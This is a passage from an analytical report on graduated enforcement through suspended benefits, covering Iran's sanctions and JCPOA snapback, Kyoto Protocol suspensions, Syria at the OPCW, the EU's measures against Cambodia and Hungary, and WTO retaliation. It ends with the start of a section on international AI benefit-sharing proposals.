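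The Board nevertheless approved the cuts by consensus. Developing countries feared a precedent for political interference in their own aid, but diplomats told DW that these countries accepted the list because ElBaradei had recommended it. They probably found it easier to accept a list that technical staff had drawn up by applying published criteria than one drawn up by Iran's opponents.

### Iran's response in 2007

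Iran kept enriching uranium, on a larger scale. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2007), issued on 22 February, records that Iran had not yet fed any uranium gas into the centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, at its main plant at Natanz. By 13 May, 1,312 centrifuges, in eight groups of 164, were running there on uranium gas. The cuts did not prevent this expansion, nor did they provoke it, since Iran had announced it in January.

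Inspectors lost some access at the same time. In January Iran rejected ten proposed inspectors and objected to 38 others it had previously accepted. On 24 March the Council passed Resolution 1747, which banned Iranian arms exports and froze the assets of more people and organisations. The next day Iran's government announced that it would reduce its cooperation with the Agency.

The reduction concerned modified Code 3.1, a rule under which a state must give the IAEA the design of a nuclear plant as soon as it decides to build one. Iran went back to a 1976 version that let it wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. It then refused to let inspectors check the design of the Arak reactor, arguing that the reactor was still far from receiving nuclear material. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (23 May 2007) stated that Iran could not change the rule alone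 and that its safeguards agreement contained no mechanism for suspending the rule.

Iran responded with a partial suspension of its own. It kept its safeguards agreement, stayed in the NPT and continued to account for its declared material. On 22 March it had accepted unannounced inspections at Natanz, and the first took place in May. Iran reacted much more mildly than North Korea, which left the Agency in 1994, perhaps because Iran still had 33 projects and a power station under construction, and could plausibly claim to be acting within the treaty.

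But the cooperation Iran withdrew mattered. In AP's *Iran partially suspends nuke cooperation* (2007), the former inspector David Albright warned that the change could help Iran build a secret backup plant. In September 2009, Iran told the Agency about a second enrichment plant, built into a mountain at Fordow, when construction was well advanced. It relied on the older rule to justify the delay. Work there had probably begun before March 2007, so the suspension alone does not explain the secrecy, though it gave Iran a legal argument for disclosing the plant late.

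### Suspension for suspension

The Council had offered to suspend its sanctions "if and for so long as" Iran suspended enrichment, and to end them completely once Iran had met all its obligations. Arms Control Today's *Security Council Broadens Iran Sanctions* points out that Resolution 1747 repeated this offer and made no new demands of Iran. The Council thus avoided one fault of the EU's procedures under Cotonou, in which demands grew as the dispute went on.

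The offer let each side test the other at little risk. Iran could restart its centrifuges if the Council did not keep its word, and the Council could restore its sanctions if the centrifuges restarted. The Agency would check that Iran had stopped them, so neither side had to trust the other's account. The offer's criteria for restoration were clearer than any in the IAEA Statute, the Cotonou Agreement or the Samoa Agreement.

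Iran refused to suspend enrichment. Its foreign minister, Manouchehr Mottaki, said that suspension was "neither an option nor a solution", though Iran would negotiate without it. Iran had suspended enrichment under agreements with Britain, France and Germany between 2003 and 2005, and thought it had received very little in return. Another pause would also have delayed its engineers while they were learning to run the centrifuges. ElBaradei (2007) called the position "somewhat of a stalemate" in *Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board of Governors*.

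The offer also had no intermediate step. The Council increased its sanctions in 2006, 2007, 2008 and 2010, but it would relax them only if Iran stopped all enrichment. If Iran had halted half its centrifuges, it would have received no relief under the resolutions. Such terms give a state that cannot accept the whole demand little reason to meet part of it.

Negotiators made progress when they began to exchange partial steps. Under an interim agreement of November 2013, Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5 per cent and diluted or converted its more highly enriched stock, but continued to enrich at lower levels. In return it received limited sanctions relief, including $4.2 billion of its frozen money in instalments. The partial steps were only part of the explanation, because by then Iran also faced heavier sanctions on oil and banking, had a new president and was talking directly with Washington.

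### How snapback worked

The interim agreement led to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which Iran concluded with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the EU in July 2015. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium and to accept much closer inspection. In return the other parties lifted most of their nuclear sanctions. Security Council Resolution 2231 ended the earlier UN measures in January 2016, once the Agency had confirmed that Iran had taken the first steps.

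Western governments worried that Russia or China would veto the return of UN sanctions if Iran broke the deal. Under snapback, the Council would vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted instead of whether to restore them, so a veto could not block their return.

A party with a complaint first took it to a joint commission of all the parties. The commission had 15 days to settle it and ministers could take another 15, while either side could ask three advisers for a non-binding opinion. The commission had up to five more days to consider the opinion, so consultation lasted about 35 days unless the parties extended it. If it failed, the complaining party could notify the Council of "significant non-performance", which started a 30-day period.

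During those 30 days the Council voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. Like any substantive resolution, it needed nine votes out of 15 and no veto from a permanent member. If it failed, the sanctions returned automatically. Any permanent member could therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing the resolution, and none could use a veto to stop their return. Russia and China accepted this in 2015, giving up much of their usual power over sanctions.

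Snapback restored all the provisions of six earlier Security Council resolutions together, however minor or serious Iran's breach. The Council could instead adopt a separate resolution with a smaller penalty, but any permanent member could veto it. Under the deal itself, if the dispute procedure failed to resolve a complaint, a government could stop performing its own commitments "in whole or in part". The United States or the European Union could therefore restore a few of its own sanctions and leave the rest suspended. Iran had warned in the deal's text that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments, also in whole or in part.

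The right to restore the sanctions through snapback would end with Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took legal effect.

### Iran's reductions from 2019

In May 2018, under President Donald Trump, the United States became the first party to leave the deal. It reimposed its sanctions, which drove away most of the trade and investment that Iran had expected. Iran kept to the limits for another year and then abandoned them in stages.

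| Date | Iran's step |
|---|---|
| May 2019 | Stopped observing the limits on its stocks of enriched uranium and heavy water |
| July 2019 | Began enriching above 3.67 per cent |
| September 2019 | Dropped limits on developing more advanced centrifuges |
| November 2019 | Resumed enrichment at Fordow |
| January 2020 | Dropped limits on the number of centrifuges |
| January 2021 | Began enriching to 20 per cent |
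| February 2021 | Ended the additional inspections it had accepted under the deal |
| April 2021 | Began enriching to 60 per cent |

The first five steps resembled a graduated suspension applied by the recipient of the benefits. Iran announced them in advance, about 60 days apart, and promised to reverse them if the Europeans made up for the lost trade. It did not restrict inspections until the seventh step. The Europeans considered these steps breaches, while Iran maintained that the deal entitled it to respond to the American withdrawal.

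Each Iranian breach was too small to justify the only penalty available at the UN, the return of all sanctions. Britain, France and Germany opened the deal's dispute procedure in January 2020, but then extended it and did not refer the matter to the Security Council. In October 2023 they and the EU took a partial measure of their own by keeping some missile and nuclear sanctions they were due to lift under the deal. By then Iran had been enriching uranium to 60 per cent for more than two years.

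The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020. Thirteen of the other 14 Security Council members objected, mainly because the United States had left the deal and so, in their view, could no longer invoke its enforcement clause. The United States declared that the sanctions had returned, but nearly all other countries ignored the declaration.

### The European notification of August 2025

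On 12 June 2025 the Agency's Board again found Iran in non-compliance because it had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in. In late June Iran suspended its cooperation with the Agency under a new law (Xinhua, *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*, 2026).

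Britain, France and Germany notified the Council on 28 August, less than two months before the expiry date. They offered to postpone the sanctions for up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. On 9 September, within the 30-day period, Iran and the Agency agreed in Cairo on procedures for restarting inspections, but the Europeans did not think this was enough.

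On 19 September a resolution to continue sanctions relief received only four of the nine votes it needed. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also received four. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions*, the earlier measures returned on 27 September, including an arms embargo, a ban on trade in missile technology and asset freezes. Resolution 1737 also returned, which restored the 2006 limits on the Agency's aid.

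### The dispute over legality

Russia, China and Iran do not accept that the UN sanctions returned lawfully. They argue that the three European governments had broken their own commitments under the deal and so could not enforce it, an objection similar to the one raised against the American attempt in 2020. Russia and China also argue that all the sanctions ended permanently when Resolution 2231 expired in October 2025. France says it never violated the deal, and Britain says the sanctions bind every UN member.

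Whether Resolution 2231 expired depends on who was entitled to give notice. The resolution provided that it would not expire if snapback had already restored the sanctions. If the European notification was valid, the October expiry date changed nothing, and if it was invalid, the sanctions had never returned. The resolution did not appoint anyone to decide whether the notification was valid. In March 2026 the Council voted 11 to 2, with 2 abstentions, to hold a meeting on the restored sanctions. The vote was not a legal ruling, but it suggests that most members accepted the sanctions or at least wanted to discuss them.

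Because of the dispute, Council members have not agreed on a chair for the committee that is supposed to oversee the sanctions. Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* reports that by September 2026 the committee had not met in the year since its return. China and Russia had also rejected eight candidates for the panel of experts that would investigate violations. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports that on 17 September the two countries vetoed a one-year extension of the panel's mandate, which 11 members had supported.

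Snapback therefore allowed the sanctions to return without the risk of a veto, but a veto could still block the arrangements for administering them. Governments that accept the sanctions can still enforce them through their own laws. Those that reject them, including two of Iran's most important partners, can keep trading with Iran under little independent scrutiny.

### Inspections to November 2026

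After the sanctions returned, Iran said the Cairo agreement no longer applied. It formally ended the agreement that November, when the Board passed another critical resolution. By then inspectors had returned to some undamaged sites, but not to the bombed enrichment plants. A new war began on 28 February 2026 and brought further strikes on nuclear facilities.

Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported on 19 November that the Agency's only inspections in the previous quarter had been at Bushehr, the power station that Resolution 1737 had exempted from sanctions 20 years earlier. Iran had not let inspectors into the bombed facilities since June 2025. It declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that year but had not let the Agency see it, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

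The largest uncertainty concerns the uranium that Iran had already enriched to 60 per cent, whose location nobody outside Iran can now confirm. AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) gives the Agency's last estimate, from before the June 2025 strikes, as about 440 kilograms. France's ambassador to the UN said this would be enough for about ten nuclear devices.

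The strikes and the Iranian law both came before the European notification, so snapback did not cause most of this. Iran's ambassador to the Agency, Reza Najafi, argued that blaming Iran for the disruption would reverse cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Arab News reports that an American diplomat had already dismissed Iran's safety concerns at the Security Council in September, arguing that inspectors had worked in Ukraine throughout a worse war. Whichever side is right about the danger, the Board had complained about undeclared sites before the bombing. The return of sanctions did end a tentative agreement on inspections, and 14 months later it had not led to a better one.

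Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* describes how the Agency has since encouraged Iran, in its report of 13 November, to take "incremental steps" towards readmitting inspectors. The restored resolutions offer Iran no relief for such steps. They contain the old offer from 2006, under which Iran must suspend all enrichment and let the Agency verify the suspension. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that the Agency knew to be working, so Iran may have come close to suspending enrichment involuntarily, but it cannot get credit for that without admitting inspectors.

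### The case for snapback and the case against it

Supporters of snapback value it because it is quick and no government can veto it. It worked that way in 2025, when the sanctions returned 30 days after the notification, although Russia and China opposed them throughout. A year later the Western powers had to use the ordinary route, and on 9 September 2026 the Board referred Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, told AFP that the referral was "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China would block any action.

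Iran took its first step in breach of the deal in May 2019, more than six years before the European notification started the 30-day clock. The clock made the last stage fast, but governments first had to decide to start it.

Critics would say that the Europeans hesitated because the penalty was so large. Snapback would have ended what remained of the deal, and probably the inspections with it, over a breach that Iran could still reverse. The long delay fits this explanation, as does the Europeans' decision to use smaller sanctions of their own in 2023. But they also blamed Washington for starting the crisis, and from 2021 they were negotiating to revive the deal, so they might have hesitated to use a smaller UN penalty too, at least in the first two years.

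A stronger objection is that snapback leaves nothing to withhold. Before the UN sanctions returned in September 2025, the Europeans could offer to postpone them, and within two weeks of their notification Iran had agreed to the Cairo procedures. Afterwards they could impose no further UN measures without Russian and Chinese consent, and Iran had already lost the benefits it expected. The threat was probably most effective between 2016 and 2018, when Iran was receiving sanctions relief and kept within the main limits. Once the United States had taken most of that relief away, Iran had much less to lose from the return of UN sanctions.

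A later agreement could keep the reversed vote but use it to restore sanctions in smaller packages. The Council had built its sanctions in layers: limits on nuclear trade and aid in 2006, a ban on Iranian arms exports in 2007 and a ban on selling Iran heavy weapons in 2010. Under Resolution 2231 these could only return together, but the resolution could have let a complaining party restore one layer at a time, each protected from a veto. The Europeans might then have answered Iran's breach of the 300-kilogram limit in 2019 with a penalty they were willing to use. However, each additional step would also have given Iran another occasion to reduce inspections, as it did in 2007 after the Council's first two rounds of sanctions.

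## 2008 to 2026: suspending one right, some products or a share of funds

If the Security Council had restored Iran's sanctions in stages, it would still have needed a way to decide the size of each stage. Other bodies have been more precise. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, a state with unreliable emissions accounts lost access to carbon trading but kept its other rights. The European Union withdrew trade preferences from about a fifth of Cambodia's exports in 2020, and in 2022 suspended 55 per cent of the money in three programmes for Hungary.

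### Greece and carbon trading

The Kyoto Protocol limited the emissions of most industrialised states from 2008 to 2012. A state could meet part of its limit by buying spare allowances from another state or by paying for projects that reduced emissions abroad. It could use these mechanisms only if it had reliable emissions accounts, which required a "national system" of trained staff, procedures and records. This condition protected other states, because a government that underestimated its emissions could sell allowances it needed itself, and the buyer would use them to cover its own emissions.

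The treaty's enforcement branch, a panel of ten members who served as individuals, not for their governments, decided whether a state met the conditions. It could not choose the size of the penalty. The member states had agreed on the penalties before any case arose, so nobody could accuse the panel of being harsher to an unpopular government. A state that failed a condition lost access to the mechanisms until it met the condition again. A state that exceeded its emissions limit had to make up the excess plus 30 per cent in the next period, and could not sell allowances in the meantime.

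Greece was the first state to lose access. In 2007 the technical work on its emissions inventory moved from a contractor to the environment ministry, and by early 2008 part of it had moved to a second contractor. International reviewers could not meet the new staff or find out what the first contractor had passed on to them. The inventory due on 15 April 2007 arrived on 23 November.

The Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Final Decision* (2008) gives the timeline of Greece's suspension. The reviewers' complaint reached the treaty's secretariat on 28 December 2007. The branch heard Greece on 4 and 5 March 2008, made a preliminary finding against it on 6 March, and gave it another chance to reply. On 17 April, 111 days after the complaint arrived, the branch confirmed the finding by eight votes to one and suspended Greece from all three mechanisms. Greece had just delivered its next inventory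 on time, but the branch did not accept this as proof that the system could keep working through another change of staff.

When the branch imposed the penalty, it also set the criteria for restoring Greece's access. Greece had three months to submit a plan for keeping its system working through such changes. Reviewers would then visit the country and examine an inventory from the new system. On 7 October the branch asked for a better plan. Ten days later the reviewers reported that the system was fully operational. Ministry staff would work alongside the contractor for the five years of its contract, and the ministry would have substitutes for absent staff and keep its own archive. According to the committee's *Decision under paragraph 2 of section X* (2008), Greece sent a revised plan and a request for reinstatement on 27 October. The branch restored its access on 13 November, 210 days after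 suspending it.

Hardly anyone in Greece lost money from the suspension. ENN's *Greece suspended from UN Kyoto carbon trading* reported that Greek companies could still use the EU's own carbon market. The state also had little need for foreign allowances, since its 2006 emissions were about 26 per cent above the 1990 level and its limit was 25 per cent above. Losing access is therefore probably not why Greece repaired its system. It had begun the work before the suspension, the work cost little, and no government would want to be the first to break the rules. The management school would see the case as a failure of capacity that a plan and outside experts could fix.

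### Longer suspensions and an early exit

The secretariat of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC) lists twelve enforcement cases against eleven states. The enforcement branch suspended six of those states between 2008 and 2011.

| State | Suspended | Restored | Months | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | April 2008 | November 2008 | 7 | National system |
| Croatia | November 2009 | February 2012 | 26 | Calculation of its emissions limit |
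| Bulgaria | June 2010 | February 2011 | 7 | National system |
| Romania | August 2011 | July 2012 | 11 | National system |
| Ukraine | October 2011 | March 2012 | 5 | National system |
| Lithuania | December 2011 | October 2012 | 10 | National system |

The median is eight and a half months, compared with 41 months for the Article 96 procedures. This difference does not prove that Kyoto's procedure was better, because it is easier for a government to hire statisticians than to risk losing an election. But the branch restored access soon after a state met the conditions. IISD (2011), a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations, noted that Bulgaria became "fully eligible" again at a meeting on 3 and 4 February 2011. The branch did not add demands about Bulgaria's climate policy.

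The four later cases in the table also involved larger sums than the Greek one. Heavy industry in Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine and Lithuania had shrunk after 1990, which left their governments with allowances to sell. The first trading period would end in 2012, so a suspended government lost selling time as well as income. All four repaired their accounts within a year.

Croatia took much longer because it believed it was right. It had added 3.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to the base-year emissions from which its limit was calculated, and reviewers rejected the addition. Its limit for each of five years was 95 per cent of the base-year figure, so the addition would have raised the five-year total by about 17 million tonnes. In January 2010 Croatia appealed to the treaty's members, claiming a denial of due process (UNFCCC 2010). Its eventual plan for regaining access included withdrawing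 its disagreement with the reviewers, according to Climate Case Chart's *Non-compliance procedure of Croatia under the Kyoto Protocol*, an entry in a database of climate litigation. For a state that disputes the finding, offering a corrective plan is a concession, which may be why Croatia took more than two years to do so.

The penalty for exceeding an emissions limit was never really tested. Canada was heading far above its limit when it announced in December 2011 that it would leave the treaty, and its withdrawal took effect a year later, before anyone had established the final excess. Japan and Russia stayed but accepted no limits for the next period. A state without a future limit has no allowances to deduct from and little need for access to trading.

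### Syria's vote at the chemical weapons organisation

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended one of Syria's political rights in 2021. Under Article XII, the Executive Council of the OPCW, the treaty's organisation, can ask a state to correct a breach by a deadline. If the state does not, the conference of all members may restrict or suspend its rights until it complies. If a breach does more serious damage to the treaty's purpose, the conference can recommend joint measures by members, and it must refer especially grave cases to the UN.

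In April 2020 OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in the town of Ltamenah three years earlier. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the sites involved in the attacks. Syria did not do so. On 21 April 2021 the conference voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote, stand for election to the council and hold office.

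The conference used no formula to choose these rights, and its choice left Syria's duties and the inspections in place. Unlike most cuts in aid or trade, the suspension did not affect the population. It also had little visible effect on President Bashar al-Assad's government, which continued to deny the attacks.

To regain its rights, Syria must complete the steps that the Executive Council set in 2020, and the OPCW's Director-General must report that it has done so. Assad's government, which knew where its weapons were but refused to declare them, fell in December 2024. The new government has offered to cooperate and has let inspectors visit suspected sites, but it may take years to meet the criteria because it first has to find sites and records that Assad's government hid.

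### A fifth of Cambodia's exports

Cambodia exports to the EU under Everything But Arms, a scheme that lets the least developed countries sell all products except weapons there free of duties and quotas. In return they must respect human and labour rights. In November 2017 Cambodia's Supreme Court dissolved the main opposition party, and in July 2018 the ruling party won every seat in the National Assembly.

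The EU's rules set a timetable for its response. The European Commission opened the procedure in February 2019 and monitored Cambodia for six months. The Commission's *Cambodia loses duty-free access to the EU market over human rights concerns* (2020) reports that the Commission sent Cambodia its findings on 12 November 2019 and allowed time for comments. It adopted a partial withdrawal on 12 February 2020, which took effect on 12 August. Cambodia had 18 months between the opening of the procedure and the first duties, and for the last six it knew exactly which products would be affected.

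The findings included serious and systematic violations of the rights to political participation, free expression and association, but also "tangible progress" on labour rights and on land disputes in the sugar sector. The withdrawal still covered sugar. If a supplier removes a benefit from the one industry where it has seen improvement, other industries have less reason to expect improvement to protect them.

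DFDL's *Cambodia Alert* (2020), a law firm's note to clients, describes the other products as lower-value garments, footwear and travel goods. Together they made up about 20 per cent of Cambodia's exports to the EU, worth €1 billion a year. Higher-value garments and bicycles kept their preferences. The Commission chose the products and therefore the size of the cut. No formula linked that size to the dissolution of a party, and the Commission could lawfully have chosen a tenth or a half of exports instead.

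The share of exports also overstates the direct cost. DFDL put the new duties at between 1.7 and 12 per cent, or €17 million to €120 million a year on €1 billion of goods. According to the European Commission's *Commission decides to partially withdraw Cambodia's preferential access to the EU market* (2020), €5.2 billion of Cambodian goods entered under the preferences in 2018. Even at the top rate, the duties would equal about 2.3 per cent of that trade. The loss could be larger if European buyers moved their orders to another country, because factories would then lose the whole sale. Factory owners and workers, who were not responsible for dissolving the opposition party, would bear most of the loss.

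The effect on trade is hard to measure, because the pandemic had closed shops across Europe months before the duties began. EU imports from Cambodia fell in 2020 and had recovered by 2022. The monthly minimum wage in the garment industry rose by only $2 a year in 2021 and 2022, to $194, after rises of $12 and $8 in the two years before the withdrawal. It then rose to $200 in 2023. The loss of trade preferences could explain the slowdown, but the pandemic explains it at least as well. A better test would compare the garments that lost their preferences with similar garments that kept them, since the pandemic affected both.

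The withdrawal did not restore political competition. In 2023 a court sentenced the leader of the dissolved party, Kem Sokha, to 27 years for treason, and officials barred the strongest remaining opposition party from that year's election. Prime Minister Hun Sen then handed over power to his son, Hun Manet. Cambodia also had other markets, and it signed a free trade agreement with China in October 2020, two months after the duties began, although negotiations had started earlier. As in the election disputes under Cotonou, the government could have lost power by complying, and saving at most €120 million a year in duties could not outweigh that risk.

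The EU has not announced that it is restoring Cambodia's trade preferences. Global Trade Alert's *EU* (2020), a database entry made when the EU adopted the withdrawal, gives no end date. Under the EU's rules, the preferences return when the reasons for withdrawing them no longer apply. The Brussels Times' *Cambodia edges closer to EU ties amid rights concerns and border peace* (2026) reports that the EU raised human rights again when Hun Manet visited Brussels in February 2026.

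Cambodia's duty-free access may expire before the political dispute is resolved. The country is due to leave the category of least developed countries in 2029, and Kiripost's *EU Says Cambodia Can Apply for GSP+ Trade Benefits After LDC Graduation* cites the EU's ambassador, Igor Driesmans, as saying that the access will last until 2032. Cambodia could then apply for another set of preferences, if it meets international standards on governance, labour and the environment. The EU would no longer have to prove a violation to withhold the benefit, because Cambodia would have to show that it qualified.

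### Retaliation equal to the harm

The Commission had this much freedom because the EU grants Everything But Arms under its own law. By contrast, when a government retaliates against a breach of WTO rules, Article 22 of the WTO's dispute settlement rules requires the trade concessions it suspends to be equivalent to the harm it has suffered. If the offender disputes the amount, arbitrators estimate how much the complaining state would have exported without the breach and subtract what it actually exported.

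The formula can greatly reduce a claim. In the 1990s the United States complained that Europe's import rules for bananas discriminated against American distributors, and asked to retaliate against $520 million of trade a year. In 1999 arbitrators allowed $191.4 million. The United States put duties of 100 per cent on a list of European products, including handbags and bed linen, whose makers had no connection with bananas. The two sides settled in 2001.

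The rule works less well for a small state. Antigua and Barbuda won a case over American restrictions on internet gambling and claimed $3.4 billion a year, but in 2007 arbitrators allowed $21 million. Even that was hard to collect through tariffs, because a country of fewer than 100,000 people buys too little from the United States for a tariff to hurt American exporters. So the arbitrators let Antigua suspend protection for American copyrights and other intellectual property. Antigua did not use the permission, and the dispute continued.

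Equivalence protects the accused state from an excessive penalty, which matters when the complaining state is the stronger one. But like proportionality in the law of countermeasures, it depends on the complaining state's loss, not the offender's gain, so the penalty may be too small to deter. WTO retaliation also does not normally recover the harm done during the years of litigation, so a member that complies as soon as retaliation begins keeps its gains from the breach. Since December 2019 the WTO's appeals body has had too few members to hear cases, so the losing party can often prevent retaliation by appealing.

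### From 70 per cent to 55: the sum withheld from Hungary

The EU suspended funds to Hungary under a 2020 regulation that allows this when breaches of the rule of law threaten the EU budget directly enough. The Commission proposes the suspension and the Council, where the member states vote, adopts it by a qualified majority, so no single government can block it. By contrast, suspending a member's voting rights under Article 7 of the EU treaty requires all the other members to agree that it has seriously and persistently violated the Union's values.

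The Commission complained about how Hungary awarded public contracts. A statistical study it had commissioned of more than 270,000 contracts from 2005 to 2021 showed that unusually many had a single bidder, and that companies linked to the ruling party had become more likely to win. Prosecutors could decline to investigate corruption without review by an independent court. Hungary had also placed many of its universities under "public interest trusts" whose boards included senior politicians.

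The Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/2506* (2022) explains how officials decided what share of Hungary's funds to propose suspending. They selected three programmes for 2021 to 2027, on environment and energy, transport, and regional development. Hungary was likely to spend 85 to 90 per cent of that money through public contracts. The Commission estimated that 70 per cent of the programmes' funding would be at risk if Hungary did nothing. Hungary promised 17 reforms in August 2022, so the Commission lowered the figure by five percentage points and proposed in September to suspend 65 per cent.

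The Council gave Hungary until November to show results, then lowered the proposed suspension by another ten percentage points for the reforms Hungary had completed satisfactorily. On 15 December, 232 days after the Commission's formal notification, the Council suspended 55 per cent of the three programmes' funds. *Council Adopted Historic Decision on Budget Protection vis-à-vis Hungary*, in the EU criminal law journal eucrim, puts the proposed suspension at €7.5 billion and the final one at €6.3 billion. The three programmes were therefore worth about €11.5 billion, and Hungary's autumn legislation saved it around €1.2 billion.

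Thirteen of the 17 reforms had steps due by 19 November. The Council found that Hungary had fully met its commitments on eight of them, including a task force against corruption, cooperation with EU fraud investigators and a public database of contracts. Counting every reform equally would have lowered the figure from 70 per cent to about 27, but the Council insisted that its assessment be "qualitative, and not merely quantitative". A new Integrity Authority, meant to stop corrupt contracts, could not verify ministers' asset declarations. Courts could overturn a prosecutor's decision to drop a case, but the law did not make clear what the prosecutor then had to do. Politicians could still sit on the boards of the trusts. A government intent on protecting its allies could have carried out all eight completed reforms and still kept these three weaknesses.

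The Council called 55 per cent a "reasonable approximation" of the risk, which is fair if the figure is read as a judgement and not a measurement. The decision does not derive the starting figure of 70 from data on stolen or wasted money, and it gives no scale that makes the completed reforms worth ten points instead of 15. The method still had a practical advantage, because Hungary could see in autumn 2022 that partial progress would reduce the cut. Its parliament passed and amended laws within weeks.

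The EU had rewarded partial progress before the cut, but that incentive weakened once the decision was in force. Except for the rules on trusts, the Council would judge the remaining reforms as a single package. If Hungary fixed the Integrity Authority but did not reform the prosecution service, it had no assurance of getting any money back.

The Council tried to keep the cost away from ordinary recipients. Under its decision, Hungary still had to pay the towns, companies and others entitled to money under the programmes, and report every three months that it was doing so. The cost would therefore fall on the national budget, and ultimately on taxpayers generally. Students and researchers had less protection. The Council also banned new EU commitments to the trusts and the institutions they ran, which shut their universities out of Erasmus+ exchanges and the Horizon Europe research programme.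 Other Hungarian institutions could still receive money from those programmes. In late 2024 Hungary passed a law on the trusts' boards, but the Commission ruled that it did not go far enough, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission considers that Hungary has not sufficiently addressed breaches*.

### What Hungary recovered and what it lost

Other EU procedures blocked far more money than this one and ran separately. In December 2023, after Hungary changed its laws on the courts, the Commission unblocked €10.2 billion. Portfolio's *European Commission unblocks €10.2 billion of cohesion funds for Hungary* (2023) reported that the corruption procedure continued to block about €6.35 billion. The release came the day before a summit at which Hungary could veto membership talks with Ukraine. The Commission said the reforms justified the release, but many members of the European Parliament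 suspected a trade, and the Parliament took the Commission to court. Overlapping procedures allow the EU to release one sum for one reform, but they also make it harder for outsiders to tell which concession led to which payment.

The suspension also gradually became permanent. EU budget rules allowed Hungary to recover suspended money in full only if it remedied the situation within two years. At the end of 2024 it lost just over €1 billion for good. Portfolio's *Megszületett a várva várt döntés* (2026) reported that by October 2026, with some money lost and some reallocated, only €4.2 billion of the original €6.3 billion was left to recover. A time limit like this raises the penalty without a new vote, which is useful if governments would hesitate to vote for the increase, but money that has expired is no longer an incentive to reform.

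Viktor Orbán's government never met the remaining conditions. Péter Magyar's Tisza party won the election of 12 April 2026, ending Orbán's 16 years in power. On 29 May, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced an agreement to release money as the new government carried out reforms (Pala, *EU unlocks billions in funds for Hungary after reform progress*, 2026). Hungary agreed to join the European Public Prosecutor's Office, strengthen the Integrity Authority and phase out the trusts. The government later said that more than 100 laws had been changed (Xinhua, *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds*, 2026).

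Hungary notified the Commission on 9 September that it had completed the reforms. Two weeks later the Commission proposed ending the suspension, and the Council agreed on 13 October, almost 46 months after the original decision. The universities can return to Erasmus+ and Horizon Europe, probably from spring 2027, once they have signed the necessary agreements. Ending the suspension cannot bring back the exchanges students missed in the meantime or the money that expired under the previous government.

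The suspension led Hungary to pass some new laws in 2022, when a specific sum depended on them. After that, the government preferred losing money to giving up control over contracts and prosecutions. The suspension may also have helped bring about the change of government. Calea Europeană's *Comisia Europeană propune deblocarea a 4,2 miliarde de euro* (2026) notes that Magyar campaigned on a promise to unblock the funds. Orbán, like Mugabe in Zimbabwe, blamed outsiders, but his opponent could tell voters exactly how much money they were missing and what would bring it back. However, Hungarians had plenty of other reasons to vote against a government after 16 years, and without a way to separate those reasons, any estimate of the suspension's effect on the vote is a guess.

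The quick restoration drew some caution. Freund (2026), in *Ungarn erfüllt Bedingungen für Freigabe von EU-Milliarden*, wrote after visiting Budapest with two fellow members of the European Parliament that the reforms largely met the Commission's conditions, but that their practical effect remained to be seen. The Commission itself had argued in 2022 that practical results would take longer to appear than new laws, yet its 2026 assessment took two weeks. The new government deserved more trust than the old one, but two weeks is too short to find out whether prosecutors pursue powerful suspects or whether more companies bid for contracts.

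The EU did not return everything at once. According to Portfolio, another €2.2 billion remains blocked over academic freedom, and smaller sums over child protection, asylum and social policy. The EU pays out Hungary's recovery plan, worth €10 billion in grants and loans, only after the Commission has checked that Hungary has taken the promised steps. The Article 7 case, which the European Parliament began in 2018, also remains open.

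## 2023 to 2026: proposals for AI agreements and which AI benefits can be cut by degrees

The EU could suspend 55 per cent of the money in Hungary's three programmes because money can be divided into any share. AI benefits vary much more in how easily they can be cut. A supplier can slow a service on its own servers within minutes, but it cannot take back a model that another state has copied. Since 2023 researchers have proposed several agreements that would offer states AI benefits in return for safety commitments, but they have worked out how to detect a breach in far more detail than how much to withhold after one.

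### What the proposals offer

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) sketched four international bodies. One of them, a Frontier AI Collaborative, would be a partnership of governments and companies that helps poorer societies obtain and use advanced systems. Ho and colleagues suggested, as one of their more speculative ideas, that such access might also persuade states to accept common rules. They expected the Collaborative to have trouble distributing general-purpose systems widely, because the same system can be used for both harmful and useful purposes. Many societies also lack the internet connections, computing power and trained people to make use of AI. Such a state would lose little if a supplier suspended its access, just as North Korea lost little in 1994.

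In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) considered sharing finished AI systems, the resources for building AI, such as compute, data and skilled staff, and a portion of the money that AI earns. They noted that tying benefits to safety rules could draw states into cooperation. But a powerful state could use the same benefits to press a weaker one into unrelated policies. The IAEA Statute forbids political conditions on aid, which is meant to prevent this kind of pressure.

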